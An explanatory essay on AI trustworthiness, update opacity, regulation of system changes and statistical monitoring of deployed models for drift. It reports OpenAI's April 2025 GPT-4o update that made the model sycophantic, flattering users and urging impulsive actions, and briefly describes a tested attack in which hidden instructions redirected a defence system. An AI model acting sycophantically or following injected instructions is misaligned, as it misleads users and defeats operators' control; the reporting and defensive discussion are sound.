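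Zanotti and colleagues reply to Ryan that the term "trustworthy" is useful because it covers ethical concerns together with reliability. In the European guidelines, accuracy and resilience to attack come under only one of seven requirements. Others include human oversight, fairness and accountability. Zanotti and colleagues give the example of software that detects skin cancer. Some systems match or outperform clinicians in tests, but some do much worse on dark skin. The systems are also opaque, so it may be practically impossible to reconstruct how one reached a wrong diagnosis, and unclear who is responsible for it.

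They therefore propose a separate notion of trust for AI that does not require good will. Like trust between people, it requires reliability and some further assurance, because people are vulnerable. Their example is only partly convincing, since poor results on dark skin are a failure of reliability for those patients that the software's average accuracy hides. Opacity and unclear responsibility are better evidence that reliability is not enough, because they would remain even if the software were equally accurate for everyone.

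Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, instead define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations. A machine's obligations come from its functions, so it can have obligations without having feelings or character. It has a design function, which depends on what its designers intended. It may also have an etiological function, which comes from the past successes that explain why people still make machines of that type. For instance, people still make knives partly because they cut.

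The main example is a cancer-detection system whose design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. The system works exactly as designed, but it is not trustworthy, because people have cancer-detection systems in order to find tumours. That purpose is the system's etiological function, and it takes priority when it conflicts with the designed function. This priority gives a principled reason why reliability relative to a specification is not enough for trustworthiness. It also explains why different systems need different properties to be trustworthy. A credit-scoring system should explain its decisions so that applicants can improve their scores, while a diagnostic system may not need to give patients an explanation they could not understand.

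The account is weak where buyers and affected people have different interests. If hospitals kept buying a triage model mainly because it reduced staff costs, that benefit would help explain why such models continue to exist, but patients would not regard saving money as the model's main obligation. The account also does not require that anyone can check whether a machine meets its obligations, so it supports the part of the ISO/IEC definition about expectations better than the part about verification.

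Dorsch and Deroy hold almost the opposite view, that reliability is enough if people communicate it well. They define trust as expecting someone to do the right thing for the right reasons. They argue that an AI system can't meet this expectation because it doesn't recognise moral reasons, and that simulating morality would only encourage people to treat machines as human. They recommend giving users reliability scores so that they know how far to rely on a system. One such score is F1, which combines the share of a system's positive results that are correct with the share of real cases that it finds. Dorsch and Deroy cite recent experiments in which such scores helped people adjust their reliance on AI.

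For Dorsch and Deroy, a reliable system must be consistently competent, including in relevant situations that have not occurred. Staff who used the Allegheny tool considered it unreliable when its score seemed to change at random between runs with no obvious change in the inputs. Dorsch and Deroy also want systems to assess the quality of their own information and adjust what they do, much as System B does when it passes on a doubtful case.

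The proposal covers only machine-learning systems trained on data with a known correct answer, or "ground truth". This excludes much of the work AI agents do, where people may disagree about the right result. Even with a ground truth, an F1 score is an average, so it doesn't show which cases the system gets wrong. The staff member using the tool can see the score, but the families who bear the consequences may never see it.

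Much of this dispute is about what "trustworthy" means. The ISO/IEC definition doesn't mention good will, so Ryan could accept everything it requires and call the result well-documented reliability. The serious remaining disagreement is about responsibility. Ryan fears that calling AI trustworthy will take responsibility away from its makers. Zanotti and colleagues fear that broadening "reliance" to include ethics instead would have a similar result, because people may then treat ethical problems as ones designers can solve by technical means. These are predictions about how people will behave, which conceptual analysis alone can't settle.

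### Would a wider notion of reliability be enough?

Engineers could object that reliability can simply be redefined to include detection, repair and auditing, which the narrow sense leaves out. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* does this with recoverability and governability. The AlphaGalileo press release *Six Criteria for the Reliability of AI* describes an even broader "profile of reliability", which includes transparency and the extent to which a system can have an obligation to its user. A definition this wide may seem to make a separate concept of trustworthiness unnecessary.

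Under the ISO/IEC definition, a system can be reliable but not trustworthy if its performance isn't "verifiable". Suppose two hospitals use System B with equally good nurses, but one stores every level and correction while the other deletes them at the end of each shift. Patients receive the same levels in both hospitals and the nurses correct the same errors, so any measure based only on how the system and nurses perform would give both hospitals the same result. But only the hospital with records can show a family what happened, or let an auditor check whether B still passes on nine tenths of its errors.

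A definition of reliability that distinguishes these hospitals has to include people's access to evidence. Governability includes that access, so the objection is correct about terminology. Engineers can call the whole set of properties "reliability", as long as they measure each one separately. But they would then need another term for performing as required without failure, and buyers could easily confuse the two terms. A vendor could quote a low failure rate, call the model reliable, and leave the hospital believing that someone had also checked the records and the arrangements for correcting errors.

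Zanotti and colleagues make a similar point about broadening the meaning of "reliance". They argue that people would have to distinguish the old meaning from the new one, and that the word would still not convey that users are vulnerable. The point about vulnerability is less persuasive, since a person who relies on a seat belt is vulnerable.

### What practitioners mean by "trustworthy"

*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* examines what "trustworthy" means in practice to people who build and manage such systems. In March and April 2026, teams in Sweden, Italy and the United States interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as telecommunications, defence, banking, aviation and government. The interviews covered generative AI both as a tool for writing software and as a part of finished products.

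The practitioners largely agreed that a system is trustworthy if it performs its intended task, does so consistently and takes no action outside that task. The last condition resembles Baier's point about the babysitter. A defence architect gave the example of a system that does its job but also contacts "some secret server somewhere". An engineering lead at a bank came closer to the ISO/IEC wording, describing trustworthiness as "a process that performs as planned, is auditable, and has strong traceability". The shared definition did not include auditing or traceability, and is closer to reliability with limits on what the system may do.

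The practitioners disagreed much more about how to establish trust. The researchers identified four approaches, which organisations often combine.

| Approach | Grounds for trust | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Good results in use | Airline crews question the schedules that a planning system produces | Feedback may come late or not at all |
| Engineering | Staged tests, risk analysis and approval points | A consultant divided an underwater vehicle's task into about 250 parts | Methods for AI are still incomplete |
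| Statistical | Results within an agreed margin of error | A defence architect would let agents retry until a result is good enough | Customers struggle to define an acceptable margin |
| Containment-based | Restrictions and checks around an untrusted model | A government platform hides personal data from its model | Duplicate models and separated data are expensive |

In this study, "operational trust" means trust based on measured outcomes, so it is narrower than operational trustworthiness. This kind of trust works best when results arrive quickly. The crew-planning lead found AI most valuable for recovering from disruptions, where feedback takes seconds, and least valuable for monthly planning, where feedback takes weeks. For the triage model, a confirmed diagnosis might arrive days after the patient has left the emergency department.

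The underwater-vehicle consultant said that engineers had given a $5 million vehicle more autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. In a later trial it went off course after the third obstacle, which was a failure of reliability, but its fail-safe worked and shut it down. A software architect for driver-assistance systems was more pessimistic about the engineering approach. The field's target is about one failure in 100 million hours, and the architect said that the industry lacked methods for showing that an AI system meets it. By the 3/n rule, testers would need about 300 million hours without a failure to show this.

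The statistical approach accepts some variation but requires people to notice when results move outside the agreed margin. The defence company had tested an attack in which hidden instructions made its system talk about puppies instead of ships. The only remedy was a full reset, which also erased everything the system had learned. The containment approach treats the model as untrustworthy from the start to limit the damage from such failures. A telecommunications architect recommended using one AI system to produce the code and another to produce the safeguards that check it, for the same reason that programmers should not be the only people to test their own work.

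The researchers' alignment hypothesis is that problems arise when an organisation gives AI more authority than its testing, data controls, containment and human oversight can support. This is consistent with the interviews, but the researchers have not yet tested it against outcomes such as incident rates.

The study is better evidence of how technical leaders think than of what stakeholders expect. Most participants worked for large organisations, and the researchers acknowledge hearing little from legal, compliance and operations staff. They used a language model to help summarise the interviews but checked quotations against the transcripts. Participants did not raise fairness and bias as main concerns. Interviews with patients, bank customers or airline crews might have produced a different definition.

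## How trustworthiness changes as a system is updated

Providers who update an AI system without retesting it run the same risk as the engineers of the underwater vehicle, because their evidence comes from a version that is no longer in use.

Leaving the system alone does not avoid the problem, because its operating conditions can still change. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) gives several examples. A hospital may replace its records software, so that the same facts reach the model in a different format. Wealthier people may move into a poor district and bring different patterns of disease. After a celebrity announces a rare diagnosis, many more patients may come in to ask about it. These are forms of drift, and the usual remedy is to retrain the model on newer data.

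Hatherley cites research in which retraining a model with additional data sometimes lowered its overall accuracy, or its accuracy for the group it served worst. Even retraining on the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different model. Updates that leave the model itself unchanged can also change the system's outputs or what they mean to the user, such as when a provider upgrades a software library, moves the threshold for an alert or redesigns the screen.

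Updates can also make what users have learned about the earlier version outdated. Hatherley cites a 2019 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, which found that such updates sharply reduced the joint accuracy of users and the model. Accuracy recovered as users adjusted, but in a hospital, errors made during that time could harm patients.

### Update opacity

Suppose that on Monday the triage model gives level two to a 70-year-old with chest pain. The provider updates the model on Wednesday, and on Thursday a patient with the same readings gets level three. The nurse can't tell whether the provider has corrected an old error or introduced a new one. Hatherley calls it "update opacity" when users cannot understand how or why an update has changed a system's reasoning or behaviour. A nurse who works at two hospitals faces a similar problem if each hospital retrains its copy of the model on local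 data.

Ordinary explanations of a model's output do little to help. They might show the nurse that blood pressure mattered most to Thursday's result, but not what had changed since Monday.

Average accuracy can also hide how much an update changed. If the share of correct levels rises from 91% to 93%, the update may have corrected 2% of cases and left the rest alone, or it may have corrected all of the old errors (9% of cases) and made new ones in a different 7%. Out of 10,000 patients, anywhere from 200 to 1,600 could get a different level than the old version would have given them.

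Ferrario and Hatherley trace update opacity to several causes. The provider may not have kept the information needed to compare the versions, users may not be able to reach it in time, or it may be too technical for them to use. A detailed engineering report solves only the first problem for a busy nurse, because the information is still too slow to reach and too technical to use.

### Trustworthiness profiles and levels

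To decide which changes matter, Ferrario and Hatherley propose a formal model. It starts with a trustworthiness profile, the list of properties that a system must keep. Each property d is paired with a measurement protocol m, which sets out how to measure it:

P = {(d₁, m₁), …, (dₙ, mₙ)}

The provider fixes the profile before release, as part of the conformity assessment. At any later time t, someone carries out the measurements and puts the results in a list, or vector:

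m(t) = (m₁(t), …, mₙ(t))

A function L then assigns this vector to one of K levels, so the system's trustworthiness level at time t is

T(t) = L(m(t))

Their toy example has one property, accuracy, and three levels with boundaries at 0.68 and 0.9. A fall in accuracy from 0.96 to 0.92 leaves the system at level three. A smaller fall, from 0.91 to 0.89, moves it to level two and calls for a response.

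Ferrario and Hatherley prefer steps to a smooth score because small fluctuations near the transition points would move a smooth score, which could cause repeated reassessments of a system that is still acceptable. This argument is only partly convincing, because steps ignore small changes within a level but exaggerate them at a boundary. Suppose the triage model's true accuracy is exactly 0.9, on the boundary between two levels, and the hospital checks 1,000 patients a month. Chance alone will typically move the measured accuracy by about one percentage point, so the level could change from month to month even if the model stays the same. The provider could reduce this problem by lowering the level only after two poor results in a row.

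A better reason for steps is that the decisions are discrete, since a hospital either keeps using a model or stops. Ferrario and Hatherley also suggest using past measurements and expert judgements to build the level function as a decision tree, which is a series of simple tests. People could then see which property caused the level to change.

### An update that raises accuracy and lowers the level

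When a system is rated on more than one property, it can improve on one and still fall to a lower level because it got worse on another. In the invented profile below, the triage model gets the highest level at which it meets every minimum.

| Property | Minimum for level 3 | Minimum for level 2 | Before update | After update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of levels that are correct) | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
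| Logging (share of decisions with a complete record) | 95% | 75% | 99% | 80% |
| Overrides (share of nurses' corrections that take effect at once) | 95% | 90% | 99% | 99% |

The update reduces the number of patients assigned the wrong level from nine to seven per 100, so measured reliability improves. But the system's trustworthiness falls from level three to level two, because one decision in five now lacks a complete record. If a patient is harmed after one of those decisions, the hospital may not be able to establish what the model did.

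This result depends on the rule for combining the properties. If the provider averaged the three figures instead and required 0.90 for level three, the score would fall from 0.96 to 0.91 and the system would keep its level. If the provider weighted accuracy more than about nine and a half times as heavily as logging, the average would rise.

Averaging makes sense only when more of one property can make up for less of another. Better accuracy doesn't help a family find out what happened, so a separate minimum for logging is easier to defend here. But with separate minimums, a narrow miss on a minor property lowers the level of the whole system, and a longer profile makes such a miss more likely.

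Ferrario and Hatherley accept that no single method determines the right measures, thresholds or scoring rule. They require a justification for each system, documented with its conformity assessment. The main burden falls on the provider, although the two want deployers to help decide how finely to specify each property. Outside scrutiny may be limited, because providers of most types of high-risk system listed in Annex III of the AI Act, including recruitment software, would both choose the scoring rule and apply it. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, these providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without an independent body.

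### Which changes users should hear about

Ferrario and Hatherley call changes non-tolerable when they go beyond anything the provider foresaw and assessed. These changes, which would include the fall in logging, require a response such as reassessment or a return to the previous version. Tolerable changes stay within the assessed limits, so the system can remain in use, but they may still surprise the people who rely on it.

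For tolerable changes, Ferrario and Hatherley propose a disclosure threshold, ε. After each update, the provider calculates the distance Δ between the current measurements and those at deployment, t₀. It informs users if

Δ(m(t₀), m(t)) > ε

The simplest distance is the sum of the absolute changes. If an update raises the triage model's accuracy from 0.91 to 0.94, lowers complete logging from 0.99 to 0.97 and leaves overrides unchanged, the distance is 0.05. A provider would tell users about this update if its threshold were 0.04, but not if it were 0.06. Improvements count towards the distance because they can also disrupt users' habits, although a provider may give more weight to deterioration.

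Comparing each version with the original catches a series of small changes that add up. But the original gradually stops being the version users know. Once they have adapted to a much-changed version, every later version that resembles it will trigger another notice. An update that restores the original behaviour will trigger none, although it reverses what users have just learned. Resetting the baseline after users have acknowledged a notice would solve both problems.

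Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate the rule with a hypothetical system that helps doctors decide whether to transfer stroke patients to a specialist centre. After eight months of use, new software on the hospitals' scanners changes the images, and the provider retrains the model on recent cases. Overall performance improves slightly and the level stays the same. But the model now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its advice on borderline cases changes. Ferrario and Hatherley recommend a short banner on the doctor's screen that gives the date of the update and the patients affected. The doctor can tap it for a summary, and a fuller record is available to auditors.

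In one example, a doctor who doesn't know about the update keeps a patient under observation four days after it, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the system stayed within its assessed limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system was introduced, but neither can show that the doctor knew the model had changed.

The proposed rule would prevent this only if the profile contained the right measurements. If the provider measured only overall performance, the distance would be close to zero and no banner would appear. To detect the change, the provider could run both versions on the same past cases and count how many recommendations differ in each age group.

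### Arbitrary thresholds, missing measures and too many notices

The formal model doesn't justify setting a threshold at 0.90 rather than 0.89. But any decision to keep or withdraw a system needs a threshold, and a provider that sets it in advance can't move it after seeing the results. Thresholds are also easier to discuss in terms of their consequences. In a hospital with 100,000 emergency patients a year, a 95% minimum for logging allows up to 5,000 incomplete records, and patients' representatives can say whether they find that acceptable.

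A more serious worry is that the provider has an interest in a high disclosure threshold, since notices are inconvenient and may alarm customers. Ferrario and Hatherley reply that the provider would be on record as responsible for each decision not to disclose, and that others could review those decisions later, but this addresses the worry only if someone does review them.

The model also requires every property to be quantifiable, and some are hard to measure. The hospital could measure human oversight by how often nurses override the triage model, but a low rate might mean that the triage model is accurate or that the nurses have stopped paying attention. A profile can therefore give a precise number for every property and still describe some of them poorly.

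Disclosure can also overload users. Ferrario and Hatherley treat overload as a failure of transparency and intend the threshold to prevent it, but it does so only if notices are rare and short. They also want users or their organisations to acknowledge notices, and regard decisions made after an acknowledgement as properly informed. That seems too optimistic, because a busy nurse can dismiss a banner without reading it, and the record would then wrongly show that she knew about the change. Ferrario and Hatherley leave tests of different designs to future work.

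Providers could reduce the need for notices by designing updates to preserve behaviour that users depend on, which is called update compatibility. Hatherley warns that this and the other remedies have significant limits or risks. For example, nurses who use the triage model may have learned to correct for a particular error. Removing the error would then disrupt their habits, but keeping it would leave the model with a known fault.

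### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update can pass the available tests and still fail to meet expectations, as happened with GPT-4o, a model used in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

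The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to reward the model during training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI published this early assessment a week after the release, and it does not establish how much each change contributed.

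Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts because the users had responded well, and it later called this the wrong decision.

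OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy, but nobody was measuring it before release. In Ferrario and Hatherley's terms, OpenAI had a property without a measurement protocol. The update would probably have passed a level function based on the existing measurements. User ratings made the problem worse, because people often like a model that agrees with them.

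OpenAI monitored early use for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as expected. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle changes and to explain their known limitations. It will also test for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the numbers look good. This promise partly answers the objection that some properties are hard to measure. The judgement of experienced testers can serve as a measurement protocol if the company decides beforehand which of their findings would stop a release.

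OpenAI's own account gives no figures for how sycophantic the model was before and after, or for how many testers had doubts. It is good evidence that favourable tests can miss an important change, but it doesn't show how often this happens. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

### How the law treats planned and unplanned changes

The EU and the United States both let providers obtain approval for some changes in advance. The EU AI Act's central term is "substantial modification", which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as a change after release that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), such a change requires a new conformity assessment, even if only the current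 deployer will use the modified system. The European Commission's *Recital 128* states that the modified system should count as a new AI system, and lists a new operating system as a change that may affect compliance.

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left this exception and the definition of a substantial modification unchanged. The duties for high-risk systems apply only from late 2027.

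In practice, it is hard to tell which changes to a system count as substantial under the AI Act. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to judge existing employees for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings, the change is probably substantial, and the retailer would become the provider of the modified system, with a provider's duties. It is less clear whether a change is substantial if the retailer only retrains the system on the latest year of applications or adjusts the scoring weights through the vendor's own settings, or if the vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one.

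In these cases, a provider can cover a wide range of possible changes in the initial assessment, which takes more work, or cover a narrow range and risk having to repeat the assessment later. CERRE recommends that official guidance include lists of changes that do and do not qualify. As of June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing its guidelines on the subject.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses predetermined change control plans to regulate updates to medical devices. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. The agency reviews the plan together with the application to market the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission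 for each one. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the manufacturer must follow the plan exactly, and any departure requires a new submission.

A plan for the triage model might let the provider retrain it every six months on data from the same hospitals. The provider could release the new version only if, in every age group, it put at least as many patients with confirmed sepsis in the two most urgent levels as the current version does. Such a plan resembles Ferrario and Hatherley's idea of assessed limits, except that the regulator examines the limits before the device reaches the market. The guidance is not binding, so manufacturers can propose another approach.

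A change approved for one system can affect others in ways the approval did not consider. CERRE describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. One system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how sensitive its alarms should be on the ward. The vendor of the risk system updates its model under a plan approved in advance, and the model becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But a "high-risk" score now refers to a different mix of patients, so the ward alarms may become less accurate although nobody has changed them. Probably neither system has undergone a substantial modification. The alarm vendor may not know about the update, and the hospital may be the only organisation able to see both the new scores and the missed alarms.

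## Monitoring a deployed system and feeding the results back

The hospital with four AI systems will only notice that its ward alarms have become less accurate if somebody regularly compares them with what happened to the patients. A monitor is a process that makes such comparisons, checks the results against a stated condition, and raises an alert when the condition fails.

### From a condition to a correction

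The thermometers that read half a degree low illustrate the steps. The hospital chooses a condition to monitor, such as whether all batches of thermometers agree. It collects each day's temperatures, compares the batches, and alerts a nurse if one batch reads low. The nurse diagnoses the cause. The thermometers may be faulty, or staff may use that batch mainly for patients with injuries, who rarely have fevers. If the thermometers are faulty, the hospital replaces them and retakes the temperatures of patients who are still waiting. A week later, it compares the batches again to check that the correction worked.

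*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a July 2026 survey of AI systems that control robots and other machines, describes a similar loop. It also lists five things to specify for each monitored condition, and the list works equally well for the triage model.

| What to specify | Example for the thermometers |
|---|---|
| The assumption | All batches read within 0.2 degrees of each other |
| The signal and how often to update it | The median temperature recorded with each batch, calculated daily |
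| The threshold | One batch is more than 0.3 degrees below the others for two days |
| The response and its deadline | Test the batch against a reference thermometer within four hours |
| The authority responsible | The senior nurse on duty, who confirms the fault or closes the alert |

The deadline matters because an alert is useless if it comes too late for anyone to act safely. The survey also recommends watching for gradual decline, such as a robot having to replan more and more often. For the triage model, a similar sign would be nurses overriding it more often each month, even if no single override looks alarming.

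Monitors can fail too. The survey lists incomplete coverage, old information, wrong thresholds, interruptions in service and too many alerts. The thermometer monitor's coverage is incomplete. If the hospital replaced every thermometer at once, all the batches would read equally low, and the monitor would miss the fault because they would still agree. A lack of recorded harm is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe. According to the survey, it may reflect limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or chance.

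### Input, label and concept drift

Statisticians describe drift with two variables. X stands for the inputs, such as a patient's age and temperature, and Y for the correct result, or label, such as how urgently the patient needed care. P(X) and P(Y) are their distributions, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each result for a given set of inputs. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) distinguishes three types of drift by whether P(X), P(Y) or P(Y|X) changes.

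| Type | What changes | Example for the triage model | Visible without labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input drift | P(X) | More patients arrive without a blood pressure reading | Yes |
| Label drift | P(Y) | A larger share of patients is gravely ill | Partly |
| Concept drift | P(Y\|X) | A new infection makes a mild fever more dangerous | No |

Real changes often combine these types. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of influenza. The flu season changes how many people are ill, while mutations and vaccines change the symptoms of those who are. The faulty thermometers cause input drift, because recorded temperatures fall, and also concept drift, because a recorded 37.8 degrees now indicates a sicker patient than before.

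Drift can also be harmless. If more young people with sprained ankles arrive in summer, the inputs change, but the model may rank these patients well. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that monitors should distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, since unnecessary alarms cause delay and expense.

### Measuring a change in the inputs

The population stability index (PSI), which is common in banking, measures input drift. Analysts divide an input into categories and compare each category's current share of cases, pᵢ, with its share in a reference period, qᵢ:

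PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The index is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they diverge. *Metric Hub* (2026), a collection of data quality measures for medical AI, gives a rule of thumb that a PSI below 0.1 is very slight and one above 0.2 is significant. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) reports a different rule, in which a change is substantial only at 0.25 or above.

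Suppose the share of patients without a blood pressure reading rises from 1% to 10% in winter. The PSI is 0.09 × ln(10) + (−0.09) × ln(0.90/0.99), or about 0.22. That counts as a significant change under one rule and a small one under the other. In the earlier example, the same change raised the rate of dangerous errors from one in 10,000 patients to one in 1,800.

A serious problem can also leave the PSI far below both thresholds. If the faulty thermometers reduce the share of patients with a recorded fever from 15% to 10%, the PSI for fever is only about 0.02, even though a third of the fevers are no longer recorded.

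Neither rule of thumb accounts for sample size or the number of categories, a criticism from earlier research that *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* reports. With ten categories, two random samples of 200 patients each from the same population have an average PSI of about 0.09, almost enough to cross the first threshold by chance. With 20,000 patients in each sample, the average is about 0.0009. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) derives standard errors for the PSI, which let analysts replace the fixed thresholds with a statistical test.

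The problem gets worse when a monitor covers many inputs. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tracked 22 inputs with a related measure and got occasional alerts even before any drift began. The alerts did not correspond to the size of the drift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes measures of input drift as only weakly correlated with losses in performance. These measures are useful for finding out what has changed, but a hospital has to count the model's errors to know whether they have increased.

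### Detecting a rise in the error rate

Suppose the triage model makes 500 decisions a day and gets 2% of them wrong, and a fault then doubles the error rate to 4%. If the hospital learns every patient's correct triage level by the end of the day, it will see about 10 errors a day before the fault and about 20 after it. The daily count typically varies by three or four through chance, so one day with a high count is weak evidence of a fault.

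A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence over several days. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954, and hospitals later adopted it along with other methods of quality control from manufacturing. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) gives the formula

Uᵢ = max(0, Uᵢ₋₁ + Xᵢ − μ₀ − K)

Here Xᵢ is the number of errors on day i, μ₀ is the normal average and K is an allowance for chance. The sum starts at zero, and the chart raises an alert when it exceeds a limit, H. The hospital could set μ₀ to 10, K to 5 (half the rise it wants to detect) and H to 10. Each day's errors beyond 15 then add to the sum. If there are 18, 22 and 19 errors on the first three days after the fault, the sum rises to 3, then 10, then 14, which triggers the alert on the third day. An ordinary day with 10 errors lowers the sum by 5, but never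 below zero, so a long run of good days can't offset a later problem.

With these settings, the chart takes about three days on average to detect the doubling. If errors are independent, it raises a false alarm less than once in six years on average. Real errors tend to cluster, as they did in the driverless-car records, so false alarms would probably be more frequent.

A higher limit reduces false alarms but delays detection. *KAISEN* (2026) measured this trade-off with clinical risk models for 16 diseases, in 48 simulated runs with an artificial shift. Doubling the limit from four to eight standard deviations reduced false alarms from 59 to 11. Detected shifts fell only from 41 to 38, while the average delay rose from 1.5 to 2.9 monitoring periods. The higher limit looks like the better choice here, although ten shifts went undetected with it, compared with seven at the lower limit.

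### When the labels arrive late

The three-day result depends on the hospital learning the correct levels on the same day. For sepsis, it may have to wait for laboratory results, a final diagnosis or news of a readmission. If the correct levels take 30 days to arrive, the first errors caused by the fault appear on the chart on day 31, and the alert comes on about day 33. By then the model has made about 330 more errors than usual, compared with 30 if the correct levels arrive immediately.

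The delay also affects the last step of the loop. If the hospital repairs the model on day 34, the chart will receive labels for predictions made before the repair for another 30 days. It will keep signalling the fault even if the repair worked, so the staff can't use it to check the repair. They should start a separate chart for the repaired version, but it will have no data for the first month.

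Solozobov calls the time before labels arrive the "blind period", which lasts days or weeks for card fraud and sometimes years for clinical predictions. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, a simulated monitor with immediate labels raised an alert soon after precision began to fall. When labels were delayed by months or years, as is realistic for mental health outcomes, the monitor raised no alert before the simulation ended.

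Providers can look for substitutes for the missing labels. Solozobov tested several on about 590,000 card transactions, with artificial drift and blind periods of 30 to 180 days. Together, the substitutes detected input drift and mixed drift in every test, but they never detected concept drift that left the inputs unchanged, which no method that uses only the inputs could detect. Fraudsters can exploit this by changing their methods while keeping their transactions similar to ordinary ones.

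Another substitute is the model's own confidence. If a well-calibrated model is 97% confident on average, its accuracy should be about 97%. But Solozobov points out that concept drift also spoils the calibration, so the estimate usually becomes too optimistic when an accurate one is most needed. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method based on disagreement between predictions and designed to ignore harmless changes. Its statistical guarantees hold only under certain assumptions about the change.

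A hospital can often detect a problem sooner by collecting some labels early. Suppose a senior nurse independently assesses 50 randomly chosen patients a day, one tenth of the total. With the expected count and allowance also reduced to a tenth, a CUSUM chart would detect the doubling after about 20 days on average, almost two weeks sooner than with complete labels that arrive a month late. This works only if the nurse's judgements are accurate enough to serve as labels, and it takes time that she could spend on patients.

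### A guarantee for continuous checking

Ordinary statistical tests are designed to be run once. If a hospital tests a stable model on new data every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. In simulations, Podkopaev and Ramdas repeatedly applied a standard test with a nominal false alarm rate of 10% as data arrived, and the actual rate soon exceeded that. Standard corrections for repeated testing kept false alarms down but made real changes harder to detect.

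Their own method compares two cautious estimates of the error rate. U is an upper bound on the rate before deployment, based on a fixed test sample. L(t) is a lower bound on the rate in use after t labelled decisions. The monitor raises an alert when

L(t) > U + ε

where ε is the increase that users are willing to tolerate. If the actual increase never exceeds ε, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, however often anyone checks. Podkopaev and Ramdas split δ between the two bounds, so that δ = δ_S + δ_T. The simplest upper bound, for an observed error rate r in n test cases, is

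U = r + √(ln(1/δ_S) / 2n)

The lower bound has to hold at every moment at once. One version is

L(t) = (Σ λᵢZᵢ) / (Σ λᵢ) − (ln(1/δ_T) + Σ λᵢ²/8) / (Σ λᵢ)

where Zᵢ is 1 if decision i was wrong and 0 if it was right, and the sums run over the first t decisions. The first part is a weighted error rate. The second is a safety margin, which shrinks as decisions accumulate. The weights λᵢ follow a rule fixed in advance and decrease over time, so that the margin stays valid without a limit on the number of decisions.

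The choice of bound can determine whether the monitor works. If the maker of the triage model found 60 errors in 3,000 past visits, r is 0.02. With δ_S at 0.025, the simple formula gives an upper bound of about 0.045, and a monitor using it would almost never detect a rise to 0.04, even with no tolerance. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes gives a bound of about 0.026 from the same visits, so the monitor could detect the rise. Podkopaev and Ramdas likewise found that monitors raised alarms sooner when their bounds adapted to the variance of the errors.

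They also tested the method on images they had distorted. For a network that reads handwritten digits, only shifting or otherwise repositioning the digit consistently did harm, although this distortion looked the mildest to a person. In another test, only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently mattered. People who judge drift by how different the inputs look could therefore intervene in the wrong cases.

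The drawback of the guarantee is slow detection when a fault appears after a long period of good performance. If the error rate can vary over time, the method tests the average since monitoring began. Suppose the triage model has run for 100 days with 2% errors before the rate doubles, and the alert limit is 3.1%. The average would take about another 120 days to pass the limit, and the alert would come even later.

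Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at each point in time and raising an alert when any test does. This changes the guarantee: false alarms will eventually happen, but the average time between them is at least 1/δ. If the hospital starts one test a day and wants an average of at least 2,500 days between false alarms, δ has to be 0.0004, which makes each test slower to respond. A follow-up study, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), shows that this kind of detector has a shorter expected delay when the rise in errors is larger.

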